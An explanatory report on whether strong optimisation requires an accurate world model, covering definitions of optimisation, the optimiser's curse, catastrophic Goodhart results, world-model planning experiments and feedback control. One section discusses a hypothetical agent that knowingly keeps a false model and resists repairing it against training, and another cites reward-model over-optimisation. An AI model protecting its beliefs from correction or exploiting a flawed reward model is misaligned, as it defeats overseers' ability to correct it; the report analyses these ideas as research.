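# Does strong optimisation of the world require an accurate internal model, or can trial and error achieve it?

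## What is the disagreement, and what do its terms mean?

Optimisation here means reliably bringing some part of the world into one of the few states, out of many possible ones, that score high on some measure. Engineers do this to a nail factory, natural selection does it to animals and a chess program does it to a chessboard. A world model is whatever inside a system lets it predict the results of its actions. Researchers in agent foundations, the branch of AI safety research that tries to describe in general terms what goal-directed systems are and how they work, study how far optimisation depends on such predictions. The question also matters outside that field, because markets, firms and laboratories all seem to get good results despite rather poor foresight.

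An exchange on LessWrong, an online forum about reasoning and AI, contains a compact version of the dispute. In *Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* (3 June 2023), the pseudonymous user azsantosk expects a powerful future AI to have a model that can generate imagined states, actions and rewards, and to search that model for better actions than its first intuition offers. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, already worked this way, searching over the moves its neural network proposed to find stronger ones. Searching a perfect model would amount to optimising the world itself, but real models have errors, and an intensive search may find a plan that works only inside the model. So azsantosk concludes that strong optimisation of the world requires "a robust and strong correlation between the world-model and reality".

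A reader objected in the comments under the post that people and corporations have very limited models of the world but still optimise, mostly by trial and error and by copying what worked for others. For example, the reader wrote, companies reduce their tax bills over time without a perfect model of anything. Their staff predict, try things and learn as they go. The reader added that science works the same way.

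The reader disagrees with azsantosk less than it seems. azsantosk asked only for a strong correlation, not a perfect model, and the reader's tax planners do predict before they try, using a poor model that they keep repairing. The two writers also disagree about what science is an example of. azsantosk sees it as a way of producing the parts of a model that are reliable enough to support a deep search, whereas the reader sees it as a process that runs in contact with the world and outside anyone's head. Others on the forum have made a much bolder claim than the one about taxes. They argue that corporations steer the future better than individuals do because they can try more things, even though their models are no better.

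Another reader noticed that a plan can run into trouble in two ways. Suppose a planner thinks there is an 80% chance that the world is in state X and a 20% chance that it is in state Y. The planner can write five steps for X, knowing that Y would become apparent at step three, and keep replacements for steps four and five in reserve. If step three would be too late to switch, the planner can run an experiment before step one to find out which state the world is in. Either way, the planner doesn't have to think again once the plan is under way, because the model already included a branch for Y. A true surprise is something no branch covers, so the planner has to revise the model and plan again. The reader compared the first case to a program with an "if" statement in it and the second to a programmer discovering a bug.

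Only a true surprise calls for iteration in the objector's sense. In practice, as the same reader granted, true surprises are hard to separate from foreseeable cases, because there are soon too many possible combinations for anyone to compute. A planner prepares for the three or thirty most likely cases and stops to think if another arises. Even a true surprise leaves much of a model accurate. Someone who realises in the middle of a road that they have been walking the wrong way will get to the pavement before looking at the map, because they are still right about pavements and traffic even though they had the wrong street.

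A reader commented that the discussion should have begun by defining "optimization", which has several related meanings. The objector then offered two: finding the best possible solution to a problem under given constraints, and improving the performance of a system. The objector explained that the objection was about the second. The request for a definition is fair, and "world model" needs one too.

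### World models and accuracy

In this report, a world model is anything inside a system that lets one predict what follows from a given action in a given situation. This definition is deliberately broad because researchers use the term for many different things. Zhu (2026), in *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents*, calls its meaning "surprisingly ambiguous".

The narrowest use of "world model" comes from reinforcement learning, the field that trains programs by reward. There, as Zidan, Pan and colleagues (2026) explain in *World Models*, the term often means just two learned functions. One gives the probability of each possible next state, given the present state and the system's action, and the other predicts the reward. *A Step Toward World Models* (2025) describes two other uses. The chip company NVIDIA applies the term to systems that learn how an environment behaves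 and generate video of it, while some researchers want predictions that depend on the system's own actions and don't care whether it can produce images of the result. *AI and World Models* (2026) quotes the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, who means something closer to a physics engine, with lasting, updatable representations of particular things and their properties. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) restricts the term to a compressed model of how the physical world passes from one state to the next. That restriction may suit robotics, but it would exclude a tax adviser's understanding of the tax code, which is the sort of model at issue here.

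A policy is a rule that chooses a system's next action based on what the system has observed so far, and it is hard to say whether a policy counts as a model. Zhu remarks that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model of the world. But if every policy contains a model, then so does a thermostat's, and the claim that optimisation needs a model becomes trivially true. The definition above is a bit stricter because it requires predictions. A thermostat's rule turns the heating on when the room is cold, but it doesn't predict the temperature ten minutes later. Whether a sufficiently good policy must contain something from which one could extract such predictions is a substantive question, and mathematicians have proved theorems about it.

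An accurate model is one whose predictions come close to what happens. Calling a model accurate means little unless one also says what it predicts and how closely. The London Underground map is accurate about the order of the stations but badly wrong about the distances between them, which rarely matters to passengers. Zhu makes the general point that a model need only capture the properties that matter for its purpose. DeepMind's MuZero, for example, started without the explicit rules of its environments and used a learned model to reach superhuman play in several hard domains. Zidan and colleagues describe that model as predicting only the quantities relevant to planning. So a model can be very good for optimisation even if it is nearly useless as a description of the thing it models.

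### Does optimisation, by definition, require a model?

Writers in this field have proposed several definitions of optimisation, which differ in how much they require of an optimiser's internal workings. If optimisation simply meant "acting on good predictions", the definition itself would settle the dispute.

The least demanding one looks only at where things end up. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, starts from a ranking of all the possible outcomes. He counts the outcomes that rank at least as high as the one that actually came about and divides by the total number. This gives p, the chance that a random pick would have done as well or better. Optimisation power, in bits, is then

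power = log₂(1/p).

Suppose a process brings about the best of 1,024 possible outcomes. Then p is 1/1,024, and because 1,024 is 2^10, the process has exerted 10 bits of optimisation. If it had brought about one of the best 32 instead, p would be 1/32 and the score would be 5 bits, since each halving of p adds one bit.

The formula doesn't refer to a model, so we can't tell from the number of bits whether a result came from a model or from repeated trials. A planner who computed the answer in advance and a tinkerer who found it after a thousand failures both score 10 bits if they hit the same 10-bit target. One of Yudkowsky's readers objected that the measure leaves out the number of trials, and this omission is serious for the present question. Someone who picks repeatedly at random from the full range of outcomes needs an average of 1,024 picks to hit a 10-bit target and 1,048,576 to hit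 a 20-bit target.

It is also unclear what counts as a "random" try, a problem that *How to measure optimisation power* raises. In Yudkowsky's example, shuffling a book's letters would take far more than a trillion tries to produce a play as good as Shakespeare's. Shuffling whole English sentences would take fewer tries, so the number of bits would be lower for the same play. Yudkowsky accepts that nobody can calculate the number for most real problems, and treats it as an ideal to measure against.

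Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, emphasises how hard the result is to prevent more than how rare it is. He defines an optimising system as a physical system that tends to move towards a small set of target configurations from anywhere in a much larger set, the basin of attraction, even when something disturbs it on the way. His first example is a short program that computes the square root of two by adjusting an estimate x to make (x² − 2)² as small as possible. At each step it calculates the slope, 4x(x² − 2), and subtracts a thousandth of it from x. From x = 1 the slope is −4, so the next estimate is 1.004, the one after it is about 1.008, and the estimates gradually approach 1.41421. If someone overwrites x in memory with another number partway through, the program carries on from there and arrives at the same answer.

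It does so within limits. With this formula, a negative x leads to minus the square root of two, and if x becomes 100 the steps grow without end, so Flint is a little too generous when he counts every number the computer can store as part of the basin. But he also says that every basin has an edge, and the example still works with a smaller basin.

Another of Flint's examples is a ball in a valley, which qualifies under his definition because it rolls back to the bottom from wherever it is pushed on the slopes. The ball contains no model, whereas the square-root program contains an exact formula for the quantity it minimises, in effect a perfect model of its very small world. Flint's definition includes both, so it doesn't require a model.

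Then he adds a robot with the goal of getting the ball to the bottom. If a barrier is placed across the slope, the ball alone stops behind it, but a capable robot lifts the ball over. Flint considers the system with the robot the stronger optimiser because it withstands more kinds of disturbance. It is also fragile in a new way, since one flipped bit in the robot's memory could make it carry the ball uphill. Flint doesn't discuss world models at this point, but it is hard to see how the robot could deal with a barrier it had never met without some idea of what lifting would do. Probably the best intuition in favour of azsantosk's position is that models are what let a system cope with disturbances that nobody built it for. The best intuition on the other side may be Flint's tree, which sprouts a new trunk when cut at the base and grows towards full size again, even though one cannot point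 to any part of it that does the planning.

A reviewer of Flint's essay argued that being an agent takes learning as well as optimisation, because an agent can steer any one of a whole class of worlds without knowing beforehand which of them it is in. The ball copes with only one valley. If "strong" optimisation means coping with many unfamiliar worlds, the case for some kind of model is stronger, but the reviewer's requirement is learning, which may or may not produce a model.

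*Selection vs Control* (Demski, 2019), which the LessWrong commenter recommended when asking for a definition, is about how a process gets feedback. Feedback here means information about the actual result of an action that changes later actions. In selection, a process generates many candidates, evaluates them and keeps the best. Demski's example is simulated annealing, a standard search algorithm that repeatedly proposes a complete solution and gets a score for it. Bad candidates along the way do no harm, since only the final output counts. In control, a process steers along a single path and cannot go back. A heat-seeking missile, for example, uses its sensors to correct its course during its only flight, and gets no information about how another course would have gone.

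Neither selection nor control needs a world model as such. Selection needs some way of scoring candidates, and actual outcomes can provide the score. In natural selection, for example, organisms live or die. *Consequentialism is in the Stars not Ourselves* (DragonGod, 2023) argues that such processes select on actual consequences and don't model expected ones. Control needs a sensor and a rule, and a thermostat has both. Demski sees plants as something like very complex thermostats, and they achieve complicated things in complicated surroundings.

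Models become relevant when a controller contains a search. Playing chess is control, because every move counts and the program can't take any of them back. But the program chooses each move by examining a huge number of continuations and picking among them, which is selection. Demski thinks that putting a search inside a controller is the best known way to build very powerful controllers. The model limits how well such a controller can perform, because the search "can only do as well as its model can tell it". The rules of chess specify exactly which position follows from each move, but hardly anything outside games comes with such exact rules.

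azsantosk's claim concerns this arrangement, a controller that searches a model. The objector had a different one in mind, in which people try things in the world and keep what works. But the company with its taxes doesn't fit simulated annealing very well either, because its failed attempts cost money. It is more like another of Demski's examples, the multi-armed bandit: a gambler faces a row of slot machines with unknown odds, and every pull that teaches something about a machine also wins or loses real money. Demski counts this as control even though the machines stay the same from one pull to the next. He also admits that selection and control are loose clusters for which he has no formal definition, and that he remains somewhat confused about them.

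*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) defines an optimiser by its internal workings rather than by what it achieves. A system is an optimiser if it internally searches through a space of possibilities for those that score high on an objective that the system explicitly represents. A bottle cap keeps water in a bottle but isn't an optimiser. The optimiser was the cap's designer, who searched through possible ways to close a bottle. Hubinger called the definition "very mechanistic" on the podcast AXRP (2021). Demski objects that it excludes control without search, and therefore anything that resembles a plant. Other critics have noted that people might not count as optimisers either, since it is far from obvious that any part of the brain stores an explicit objective.

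Even this strict definition, which requires internal search, does not always require a world model. Planning programs qualify as optimisers, and they need a world model because they must evaluate a plan before it is carried out. The learning algorithms that train neural networks also qualify, but they can search without a world model because they score settings of the network's parameters by how the network actually performs.

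Only one of the definitions mentions prediction. The LessWrong wiki entry *Optimization*, which Yudkowsky last edited in May 2026, defines an optimisation process as one that searches for actions and plans that it predicts will hit an otherwise improbable target. The entry contrasts Stockfish, a chess program, with a ball rolling down a mountain. An observer can predict that Stockfish will win far more easily than where it will move next. The ball's path is easier to predict from the local slope than from the assumption that it is heading for the foot of the mountain, since it may get stuck in a pit halfway. So the ball, which Flint accepts, barely counts as an optimiser under this definition. However, the entry doesn't quite keep to its own definition, because it also calls natural selection a naturally occurring optimiser, and natural selection predicts nothing.

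The dispute is therefore about facts or mathematics, so choosing a definition won't settle it. As in the opening paragraph, optimisation means a process that reliably moves some part of the world into a small set of states that score high on some measure. This definition takes the small target from Yudkowsky's measure and the reliability from Flint, and it doesn't specify how the process works internally.

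### A pile of rocks

The two camps differ mostly over where options are compared. Search in the model means comparing options by their predicted results before acting, while search in the world means carrying them out and comparing the observed results. Trial and error is repeated search in the world in which each result influences the next attempt. The blind picker of 1,024 outcomes isn't really using trial and error, because they learn nothing from one pick to the next.

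An example from the agent foundations literature shows how similar the two kinds of search can be. Someone has a large pile of rocks and a reference weight, and wants the heaviest rock that doesn't exceed the reference. They use a balance scale to compare each rock with the reference, and discard the rock if it is heavier. Otherwise, they compare it with the best rock so far and keep the heavier of the two. The last rock kept is the answer. This is search in the world, and the searcher never knows what any rock weighs.

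Alternatively, the searcher weighs everything on a numerical scale and types the weights into a spreadsheet. The same algorithm then runs down the column, discarding an entry if it exceeds the reference and otherwise comparing it with the best so far and keeping the larger. This is search in the model. It has an extra step at the end, because the searcher has to find the rock with the chosen weight, which could take a long time if the rocks aren't labelled.

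Searching with the balance requires only that the balance works. Searching the spreadsheet requires a scale that doesn't drift between the first rock and the last, readings fine enough to tell similar rocks apart, a file without typing errors and a correct match between rows and rocks. A failure in any of these can make the model differ from the pile, and the search won't detect it. The basic argument for searching in the world is that it relies on fewer assumptions, so it can go wrong in fewer ways.

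The spreadsheet's advantage is that it can be reused. The searcher can fill it in before the reference weight arrives, or before knowing what the task will be. Afterwards the searcher can use it to answer other questions, such as which rock is heaviest or which set of rocks adds up to a given weight. A map has the same advantage. For one trip across a town, measuring a few routes might take less work than surveying every street, but thousands of people can plan their trips with a finished street map.

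Suppose there are 1,000 rocks and only a balance. Searching in the world takes one or two weighings per rock, so each new reference weight requires between 1,000 and 2,000 weighings. The searcher could instead begin by sorting all the rocks, which takes roughly 10,000 weighings with a good method, and write the order down. Each new reference weight then needs only about ten weighings, because the searcher can compare it with the middle rock, then with the middle of the half that remains, and so on. For a single reference weight, sorting first takes more weighings than searching. It starts to take fewer in total after somewhere between five and eleven reference weights, and for a hundred it takes about 11,000 weighings instead of 100,000 to 200,000.

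This assumes that the next task is about weight. If the task is to find the most beautiful rock, a list of masses won't help, however precise it is. Anyone who builds a model before knowing the task has to guess which properties will matter.

Several readers of the example doubted that it shows a real distinction. One argued that the information about the rocks exists in both cases and is just stored in different places, and that the spreadsheet is itself a physical object in the world. Others described cases that mix the two. A missile may navigate by satellite until it nears the target, then by its own sensors. A person looking for an ice cream stand in a park keeps glancing between the phone and the trees, and the brain presumably merges both into a single guess about where to walk. On this view, most practical optimisation goes back and forth between model and world, and the difference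 is one of degree.

That seems right, and the tax planners who "predict, try things and learn" are also a mixed case. But a difference of degree can still be large, and this one can be measured by how many real trials a process uses for each option it considers. The searcher with the balance needs a trial for every comparison, while the searcher with the finished spreadsheet can compare millions of combinations and go to the pile only once. This difference hardly matters when trials are easy and harmless, as with rocks, but it matters a great deal with drugs or bridges.

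### Four questions in one

"Does strong optimisation require an accurate model?" combines several questions, and evidence on one often has little bearing on the others. The easiest to get wrong is whether a system needs any model at all. The ball and the thermostat both optimise without one, but nobody would call either a strong optimiser. It is still an open question whether a system could meet the reviewer's standard, steering many unfamiliar worlds, without a model.

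How accurate the model must be is a separate question, which neither side of the original exchange answers precisely. "Robust and strong correlation" has no numerical threshold. The objector observes that companies lack perfect models, but this doesn't contradict the requirement, since a model can be far from perfect and still correlate strongly with the facts.

The disagreement also depends on what the model must be accurate about. MuZero's model covers what planning needs, and the lost walker's was accurate about pavements but not about streets. When someone says that a firm or a scientist succeeded with a wrong model, the model may still have been right about everything the success depended on.

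Finally, the objector is surely right that trying things can stand in for knowing things, but it can take many trials. Blind picking, the crudest method, needs an average of 1,024 picks to hit a 1-in-1,024 target. Bacteria can easily make that many attempts, and so can a program that plays games against itself. A company that files one tax return a year gets only ten results in a decade, and ten blind picks have about a 1% chance of hitting the target. If companies regularly do much better than that, something must be helping them, such as a model, other companies' results or feedback that arrives more than once a year.

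## What goes wrong when a strong search runs on an inaccurate model?

azsantosk's case for an accurate model rests on what a search does with the model's mistakes. A planner goes through many possible plans and picks the one with the highest predicted reward. A plan can have a high predicted reward because it is good or because the model overrates it, and the prediction alone doesn't reveal which. So the winning plan tends to be one that the model overrates. A deeper search covers more plans, including more overrated ones, and the winner has to beat them all. This is how a search can end with a plan that works only inside the model, like a tax scheme that works only on paper.

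*Optimization happens inside the mind, not in the world* illustrates this with chess. When two strong engines play each other, both sometimes calculate that they are slightly ahead, and they can't both be right. This happens because each engine steers towards positions it rates highly, and their evaluations aren't exact opposites. Even if they agree about nearly every position, the game is likely to reach one where they disagree, because both engines steer towards such positions. azsantosk expects a stronger version of this effect when agents with different models compete in the real world, and a somewhat similar one when a single agent works on a difficult problem.

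Strong engines still play far better than any human, even though they overrate some positions. By this argument, a planner will expect too much from its chosen plan, but whether the plan is bad depends on the size and kind of the model's errors.

### The optimiser's curse

Smith and Winkler (2006) named the overestimate in *The Optimizer's Curse*. They imagine someone choosing among several options with an estimate of each one's value. The estimates are unbiased, meaning that each is right on average. Suppose there are three options, all with a true value of zero, and the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates is then 0.85 on average, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 and gets 0. With ten options, the average disappointment is 1.54.

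*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short, general proof that when estimates are unbiased, the highest estimate does not underestimate that option's value on average. The chosen option, which has the highest estimate, has an estimate at least as high as that of the best option, which has the highest true value. The chosen option's true value is no higher than the best option's, so its error (estimate minus true value) is at least as large. The best option's error is zero on average because the estimates are unbiased, so the chosen option's average error is zero or more.

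Only errors that differ between options can change which one the search picks. Smith and Winkler mention a company comparing several ways to develop one oil field. If the company overestimates the amount of oil, every option looks too good, but the ranking may well stay the same.

Three worthless options are an extreme case, since there is nothing good to find. Suppose instead that the true values vary too. Each candidate has a true value V and an error X, both drawn independently from a standard normal distribution (mean 0, standard deviation 1), and the planner sees only the estimate U = V + X. Variances add, so U has a variance of 2 and a standard deviation of √2, about 1.41. V and X contribute equally to U, so on average half of any estimate is real:

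E[V | U = u] = u/2.

The highest of 100 draws from a standard normal distribution averages about 2.51. The best-looking of 100 candidates therefore has an estimate of about 2.51 × 1.41 = 3.55 and a true value of about half that, 1.77. For a million candidates, the highest draw averages about 4.86, which gives an estimate of about 6.9 and a true value of about 3.4. The last column of the table repeats the calculation with errors three times as large.

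| Candidates searched | Predicted value of the winner | True value of the winner | True value with a perfect model | True value if errors are three times as large |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.18 | 1.09 | 1.54 | 0.49 |
| 100 | 3.55 | 1.77 | 2.51 | 0.79 |
| 10,000 | 5.45 | 2.72 | 3.85 | 1.22 |
| 1,000,000 | 6.88 | 3.44 | 4.86 | 1.54 |

As the search gets larger, the result falls further short of the model's prediction, but the result itself also improves. A planner that relied on this model and searched a million candidates would overestimate its result by 3.4 units, but would still get nearly twice as much as one that stopped at 100. The model is mediocre, with as much error as information, yet it supports quite strong optimisation.

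The table also lets us quantify the "strong correlation" that azsantosk asks for. With normal distributions, the real gain equals the gain from a perfect model multiplied by the correlation between estimates and true values. That correlation is 0.71 in the main example and 0.32 with the larger errors. More search can make up for a worse model, but the number of candidates needed rises steeply as the model gets worse. With the larger errors, a planner gains less from searching a million candidates than it gains from 100 in the main example, and it would need to search roughly 50 million to match that gain.

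### When harder selection stops helping

azsantosk also asked for the correlation to be "robust", and this turns out to matter more. Goodhart's law holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. The worked case escapes the worst of this because normal distributions have thin tails: very large errors are extremely rare. Thomas Kwa and Drake Thomas examined what happens without thin tails in *When is Goodhart catastrophic?*

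Among draws from a normal distribution that are at least 4 standard deviations above the mean, fewer than 1% are at least 5 above it. Because each further step is so improbable, a very high estimate most likely comes from a fairly good option combined with a fairly large error in its favour. If large errors are more common than in a normal distribution, it most likely comes from an ordinary option with one enormous error.

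Suppose true values are normally distributed as before, but the model overrates one candidate in 100 by more than 10 units, one in 10,000 by more than 100 and one in a million by more than 1,000. In a search of a million candidates, the largest error will be around 1,000 and typically hundreds of units above the next largest. The true values all lie between about −5 and 5, so they have almost no effect on which candidate the search picks. The model rates that candidate at around 1,000, but its true value is on average about the same as that of a candidate picked at random.

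Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general version. They model selection as accepting only candidates whose estimate V + X is at least some threshold t, and ask what happens to the average true value as t rises. It falls back to the average of all candidates, as if there had been no selection, under these conditions:

- V and X are independent, and V has a finite mean.
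- X is subexponential, which roughly means that when two errors add up to something huge, one of them is nearly always responsible for almost all of it.
- V has a sufficiently thinner tail than X. For some p > 1, the ratio tᵖ · P(V > t) / P(X > t) goes to zero as t grows.

They also prove that the average true value grows without limit as selection gets stricter if the true value V and the error X are independent, V has a finite mean but no upper limit, and the error's tail is thin enough that P(X > t + 1) / P(X > t) goes to zero. Normally distributed errors meet the tail condition. Even heavy-tailed errors do no lasting harm if V's tail is sufficiently heavier, because selection then mainly favours high V.

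A commenter objected to the word "catastrophic", because a planner that ends up doing no better than a random pick is only back where it started. The objection is fair as far as the theorem goes, and under independence the average true value cannot fall below that of a random pick. But the real gain can still shrink as the search gets stronger, although it never does in the worked case. In one of Kwa and Thomas's examples, mild selection raises the average true value and further selection brings it back down.

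The weakest part of this argument is its assumption that errors are independent. Another commenter noted that a measure usually fails because it behaves differently in unfamiliar situations, which produces errors that don't resemble random noise. For example, smiling faces are a good sign of happy people until someone fills the world with smiling dolls.

Kwa and colleagues accept that the independence assumption is unrealistic, and give an example of how badly the favourable result can fail without it. True values are standard normal. The model's errors are normal with a standard deviation of 2 for options worth between −1 and 1, and zero for all others. This model is more accurate than one with the same errors everywhere, yet it is worse for a very hard search. It never overestimates the excellent options, so almost all of the highest estimates belong to mediocre ones. As the search selects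 for higher and higher estimates, the average true value of the selected options approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and colleagues think. An option worth 1 needs a slightly smaller error than other mediocre options to pass a given threshold, and far out in the tail a slightly smaller error is much more likely. Their point still holds, because with independent errors the average would have grown without limit.

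They also tested two reward models, which are programs that score a language model's answers. The scores looked consistent with thin tails. But Gao, Schulman and Hilton had found that optimising hard against such programs does lower the true quality of the answers. Kwa and colleagues think this is probably because the errors in the scores depend on the true quality.

### A planner that abandons its own solutions

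Tian, Wen and Li (2026), in *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, measured the effect in current learned world models. These models predict the results of actions in a compressed representation of camera images. In the Wall task, an agent has to go through a door between two rooms to reach a goal. The planner samples 300 action sequences, predicts where each would lead, keeps the 30 that seem to end nearest the goal and samples the next 300 near those. It repeats this for 30 rounds. Tian and colleagues ran the planner on 148 problems and carried out its current plan in the simulator after every round.

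The plans solved 56% of the problems after 11 rounds, 39% after 30 and 28% after 60, even though the predicted distance from the goal kept falling. The final plan at 30 rounds failed on 52% of the problems that an earlier plan had solved. The predicted distance was hardly better than chance at distinguishing failing plans from working ones.

The cause was a systematic error in the recorded positions. In the training images the agent moved two units for each unit of action, but the recorded positions showed only one. The model therefore predicted half the true movement, and the planner found plans with oversized actions that the model wrongly predicted would end at the goal. On average, 85% of the predicted difference between two candidates was real in round 10, but only 44% was real by round 20, so the planner was then choosing mostly on the model's errors. When Tian and colleagues corrected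 the positions and retrained the model, the final plans solved 82%.

Wall is a severe case. Across thirteen combinations of model, task and planner, seven lost between 14% and 68% of the problems they had solved earlier in the search. The other six lost at most 8%, and two of them lost none. All of these models were imperfect, so knowing that a model is imperfect isn't enough to predict how many solved problems a long search will lose.

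A theorem in *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) is consistent with this, although it seems at first to contradict it. The paper calls a model exploitable if it ranks any two policies in the wrong order. If the planner can vary its policy continuously, every model is exploitable unless it ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same value. But one misranked pair is enough to make a model exploitable, however small the difference, and the model in the worked case is useful even though it constantly misranks pairs. The theorem therefore allows an imperfect model to mislead only a little. For such models, the paper has a more informative result about how far ahead a planner can safely look.

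### Remedies and their limits

azsantosk doesn't consider the problem insurmountable. An agent can include its own search in its model, so that it expects the winning plan to be overrated. Smith and Winkler's remedy is a simple version of this: treat each estimate as a noisy measurement and move it towards what one would have expected beforehand. In the worked case this means halving every estimate. The disappointment then disappears, though the planner still picks the same candidate, because halving everything leaves the order unchanged.

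Correcting for noise does change the choice if some estimates are noisier than others. Eric Neyman's *How much do you believe your results?* gives the example of a research programme that runs 1,000 fairly precise trials of health measures, with an error of 1, and 1,000 imprecise ones, with an error of 3. True quality varies equally in both groups. The best result will be around 10 among the imprecise trials and around 4.6 among the precise ones. But the expected true value is only 10% of an imprecise result and 50% of a precise one, or about 1.0 and 2.3 for these two. The ten measures with the highest raw results would come almost entirely from the imprecise trials, while the top ten after correction would come almost entirely from the precise ones. Ben-Haim questions where the probabilities needed for the correction would come from.

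Researchers often train several models and penalise plans on which the models disagree, treating disagreement as a rough sign of model error. When Tian and colleagues tried this with five models on the Wall task, success rose from 39% to 61%. It probably rose no further because models that learn from the same faulty records can agree on the same mistake. Stopping the search early, at the best round, gave 56% success.

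Their own method did better, at 76%. It uses a small extra network to infer which actions would have produced the predicted states, and penalises plans whose actions don't match the inferred ones. It gave no significant gain for the planners that had lost few solutions, and in one of those cases success fell from 67% to 52%.

Another remedy is to plan only a few steps ahead, so that errors have less time to accumulate. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* calculates how many steps are safe. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1. Let δ be the most by which the model ever misstates the probability of what happens next, and let ε be the largest misjudgement that the designer will tolerate. The model and reality will never disagree about two policies by more than ε each way if the planning horizon is at most

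H = [(1 + ε) + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

The horizon H is 1/(1 − γ), where γ is the factor by which the planner discounts each further step. With an error of one percentage point (δ = 0.01) and a tolerance of one step's full reward (ε = 1), H is 11 steps. Reducing the error a hundredfold, to 0.0001, extends H to 101 steps. So a model has to become about a hundred times more accurate to support plans ten times as long. This is a guarantee for the worst case, and many models will do better.

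Short plans often fail when the target is far away, even if the model is perfect. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, measured this on sixteen simulated robot-arm tasks. Their planner looked five steps ahead and chose the actions that brought it closest to a target. When they replaced the learned model with the simulator itself, which predicts perfectly, the success rate was 92% with the target five steps away and 41% with the target twenty steps away. With the learned model, the success rate at twenty steps was 40%, so perfect predictions raised it by only one percentage point.

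The trouble was that the planner scored each plan by its distance from the target after five steps. When the target is much further away than that, good and poor plans can end up about equally far from it, so their scores barely differ. A good plan may even have to increase the distance at first, for example by moving the gripper into position before grasping. For distant goals, planning once with the learned model and a five-step look-ahead succeeded in 23% of attempts. Looking as far ahead as the goal raised this to 47%, even though errors had longer to build up. Success rose to 76% when the planner was given subgoals five steps apart and also replanned along the way, but the subgoals came from an expert's demonstration, so the expert had already done the long-range planning.

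The remaining remedy is to model only what affects the decision. Christopher Grimm and colleagues formalised this in 2020 as value equivalence, which is defined for a chosen set of policies and a chosen set of ways to score states. A model is value-equivalent to reality if, for every combination of the two, it correctly predicts what the policy will earn in the next step plus the score of the state it leads to. The model can be wrong about everything else. MuZero was the best-known success of this approach. According to *On the role of planning in model-based deep reinforcement learning* (2020), its model learned only from rewards, values and policies. Training it to predict observations as well made the model slightly more accurate but didn't much change how MuZero behaved.

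*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) explains that the more policies and scores a model has to get right, the fewer models qualify, until only the true one is left. A strong search considers many policies, so its model can be simplified less.

*What model does MuZero learn?* (He, Moerland and colleagues, 2023) reports this problem on two simple control tasks and the Atari game Breakout. MuZero's model became less accurate as the policy under evaluation moved away from the ones that had produced its training data, which limited how much planning could improve on existing behaviour. MuZero coped partly because, instead of searching freely, it favours moves that already have a high probability under its learned policy, and the model is more accurate about those.

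*Beyond the Next Step* (2026) describes how current planners of this kind commonly skip reconstructing images to concentrate on what matters for decisions. However, *Calibrated Value-Aware Model Learning with Probabilistic Environment Models* (2025) proves that MuZero's training method and related methods are uncalibrated for models that predict probabilities, meaning that the model with the best training score may not be the correct one.

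### Knowing the model is wrong and not caring

All these remedies assume that the planner, or its designer, wants the model to match reality. azsantosk argues that an agent might knowingly leave a mismatch uncorrected. Suppose an agent's model falsely predicts that any forbidden action, such as deceiving people, ends everything with a terrible reward. The agent has enough information about its own training to work out that the prediction is false, and it could repair the model. But it leaves the error in place because it evaluates the repair with its current model, which predicts that a repaired agent would take forbidden actions and so receive the terrible reward.

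The reasoning is coherent, but it assumes that the agent chooses whether to repair its model. In most learning systems, new data change the model regardless of what the planner would choose, so azsantosk has to stipulate that training doesn't correct this belief. Describing the agent as having one wrong model is also a little misleading. If it can work out that forbidden actions are harmless to it, it has an accurate prediction as well as the false one but doesn't use the accurate one to score plans, so the false prediction works more like a prohibition than a mistake about the world.

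An agent does have a reason to correct ordinary mistakes. If it wants to reach the far room and its model represents its distance estimates as unreliable, it can use that model to predict that better estimates would get it there more often. So azsantosk's argument shows that an agent could protect certain errors if its goals depended on them, but azsantosk reports no experiment in which a system did so. The argument also doesn't remove the need for accuracy, since an agent that ignores a mismatch between its model and reality still gets whatever its plan produces in the real world. azsantosk concludes that it may be possible, though very challenging, to build agents whose models stay stable even though they don't match reality well outside some domains.

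## How does feedback from the world make up for errors in a model?

A planner that carries out a whole plan without checking the results along the way gets the full effect of its model's errors. The companies in the LessWrong objection see the result of each step before they choose the next, so they can get by with a much worse model. It is easiest to see how much worse the model can be in a case small enough to calculate.

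### A heater with the wrong model

Suppose a controller has to make a room 20 degrees warmer. According to its model, each unit of heating power adds 1 degree, but the true figure is 1.5. If the controller acts only once, it sets the power to 20 units and the room warms by 30 degrees, which is 10 too many.

Now suppose the controller has a thermometer. The room is 10 degrees too warm, so the controller takes away 10 units, which cools the room by 15 degrees and leaves it 5 too cold. It then adds 5 units, and the room ends up 2.5 too warm. The errors, measured as target minus actual temperature, are 20, −10, 5, −2.5 and so on. After ten adjustments, the room is within a fiftieth of a degree of the target. The power settles at about 13.3 units, which according to the model should give only 13.3 degrees. The controller therefore finds the right power without correcting its model.

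The general rule takes one line of algebra. Let a be the true effect of one unit of power, b the effect that the model assumes and e the present error. The controller adds e/b units, which changes the temperature by a × e/b, so

new error = e − a × (e/b) = (1 − a/b) × e.

The errors shrink to zero only if the factor (1 − a/b) lies between −1 and 1, which means the true effect is more than zero and less than twice the assumed effect. The table shows what happens when the model assumes an effect of 1. Some rows require a device that can cool as well as heat.

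| True effect of one unit | Factor | Errors |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 20, 0 |
| 1.5 | −0.5 | 20, −10, 5, −2.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.9 | 20, 18, 16.2, 14.6 |
| 2 | −1 | 20, −20, 20, −20 |
| 2.5 | −1.5 | 20, −30, 45, −67.5 |
| −1 | 2 | 20, 40, 80, 160 |

The model therefore needs the right sign for the controller's effect and roughly the right size, though it can overestimate the size by more than it can underestimate it. A controller that overestimates its effect tenfold still reaches the target, although it needs 22 adjustments to remove 90% of the error. A controller that underestimates its effect by half or more never reaches it. An engineer who is unsure of the effect should assume a strong one and make small corrections, although this takes longer.

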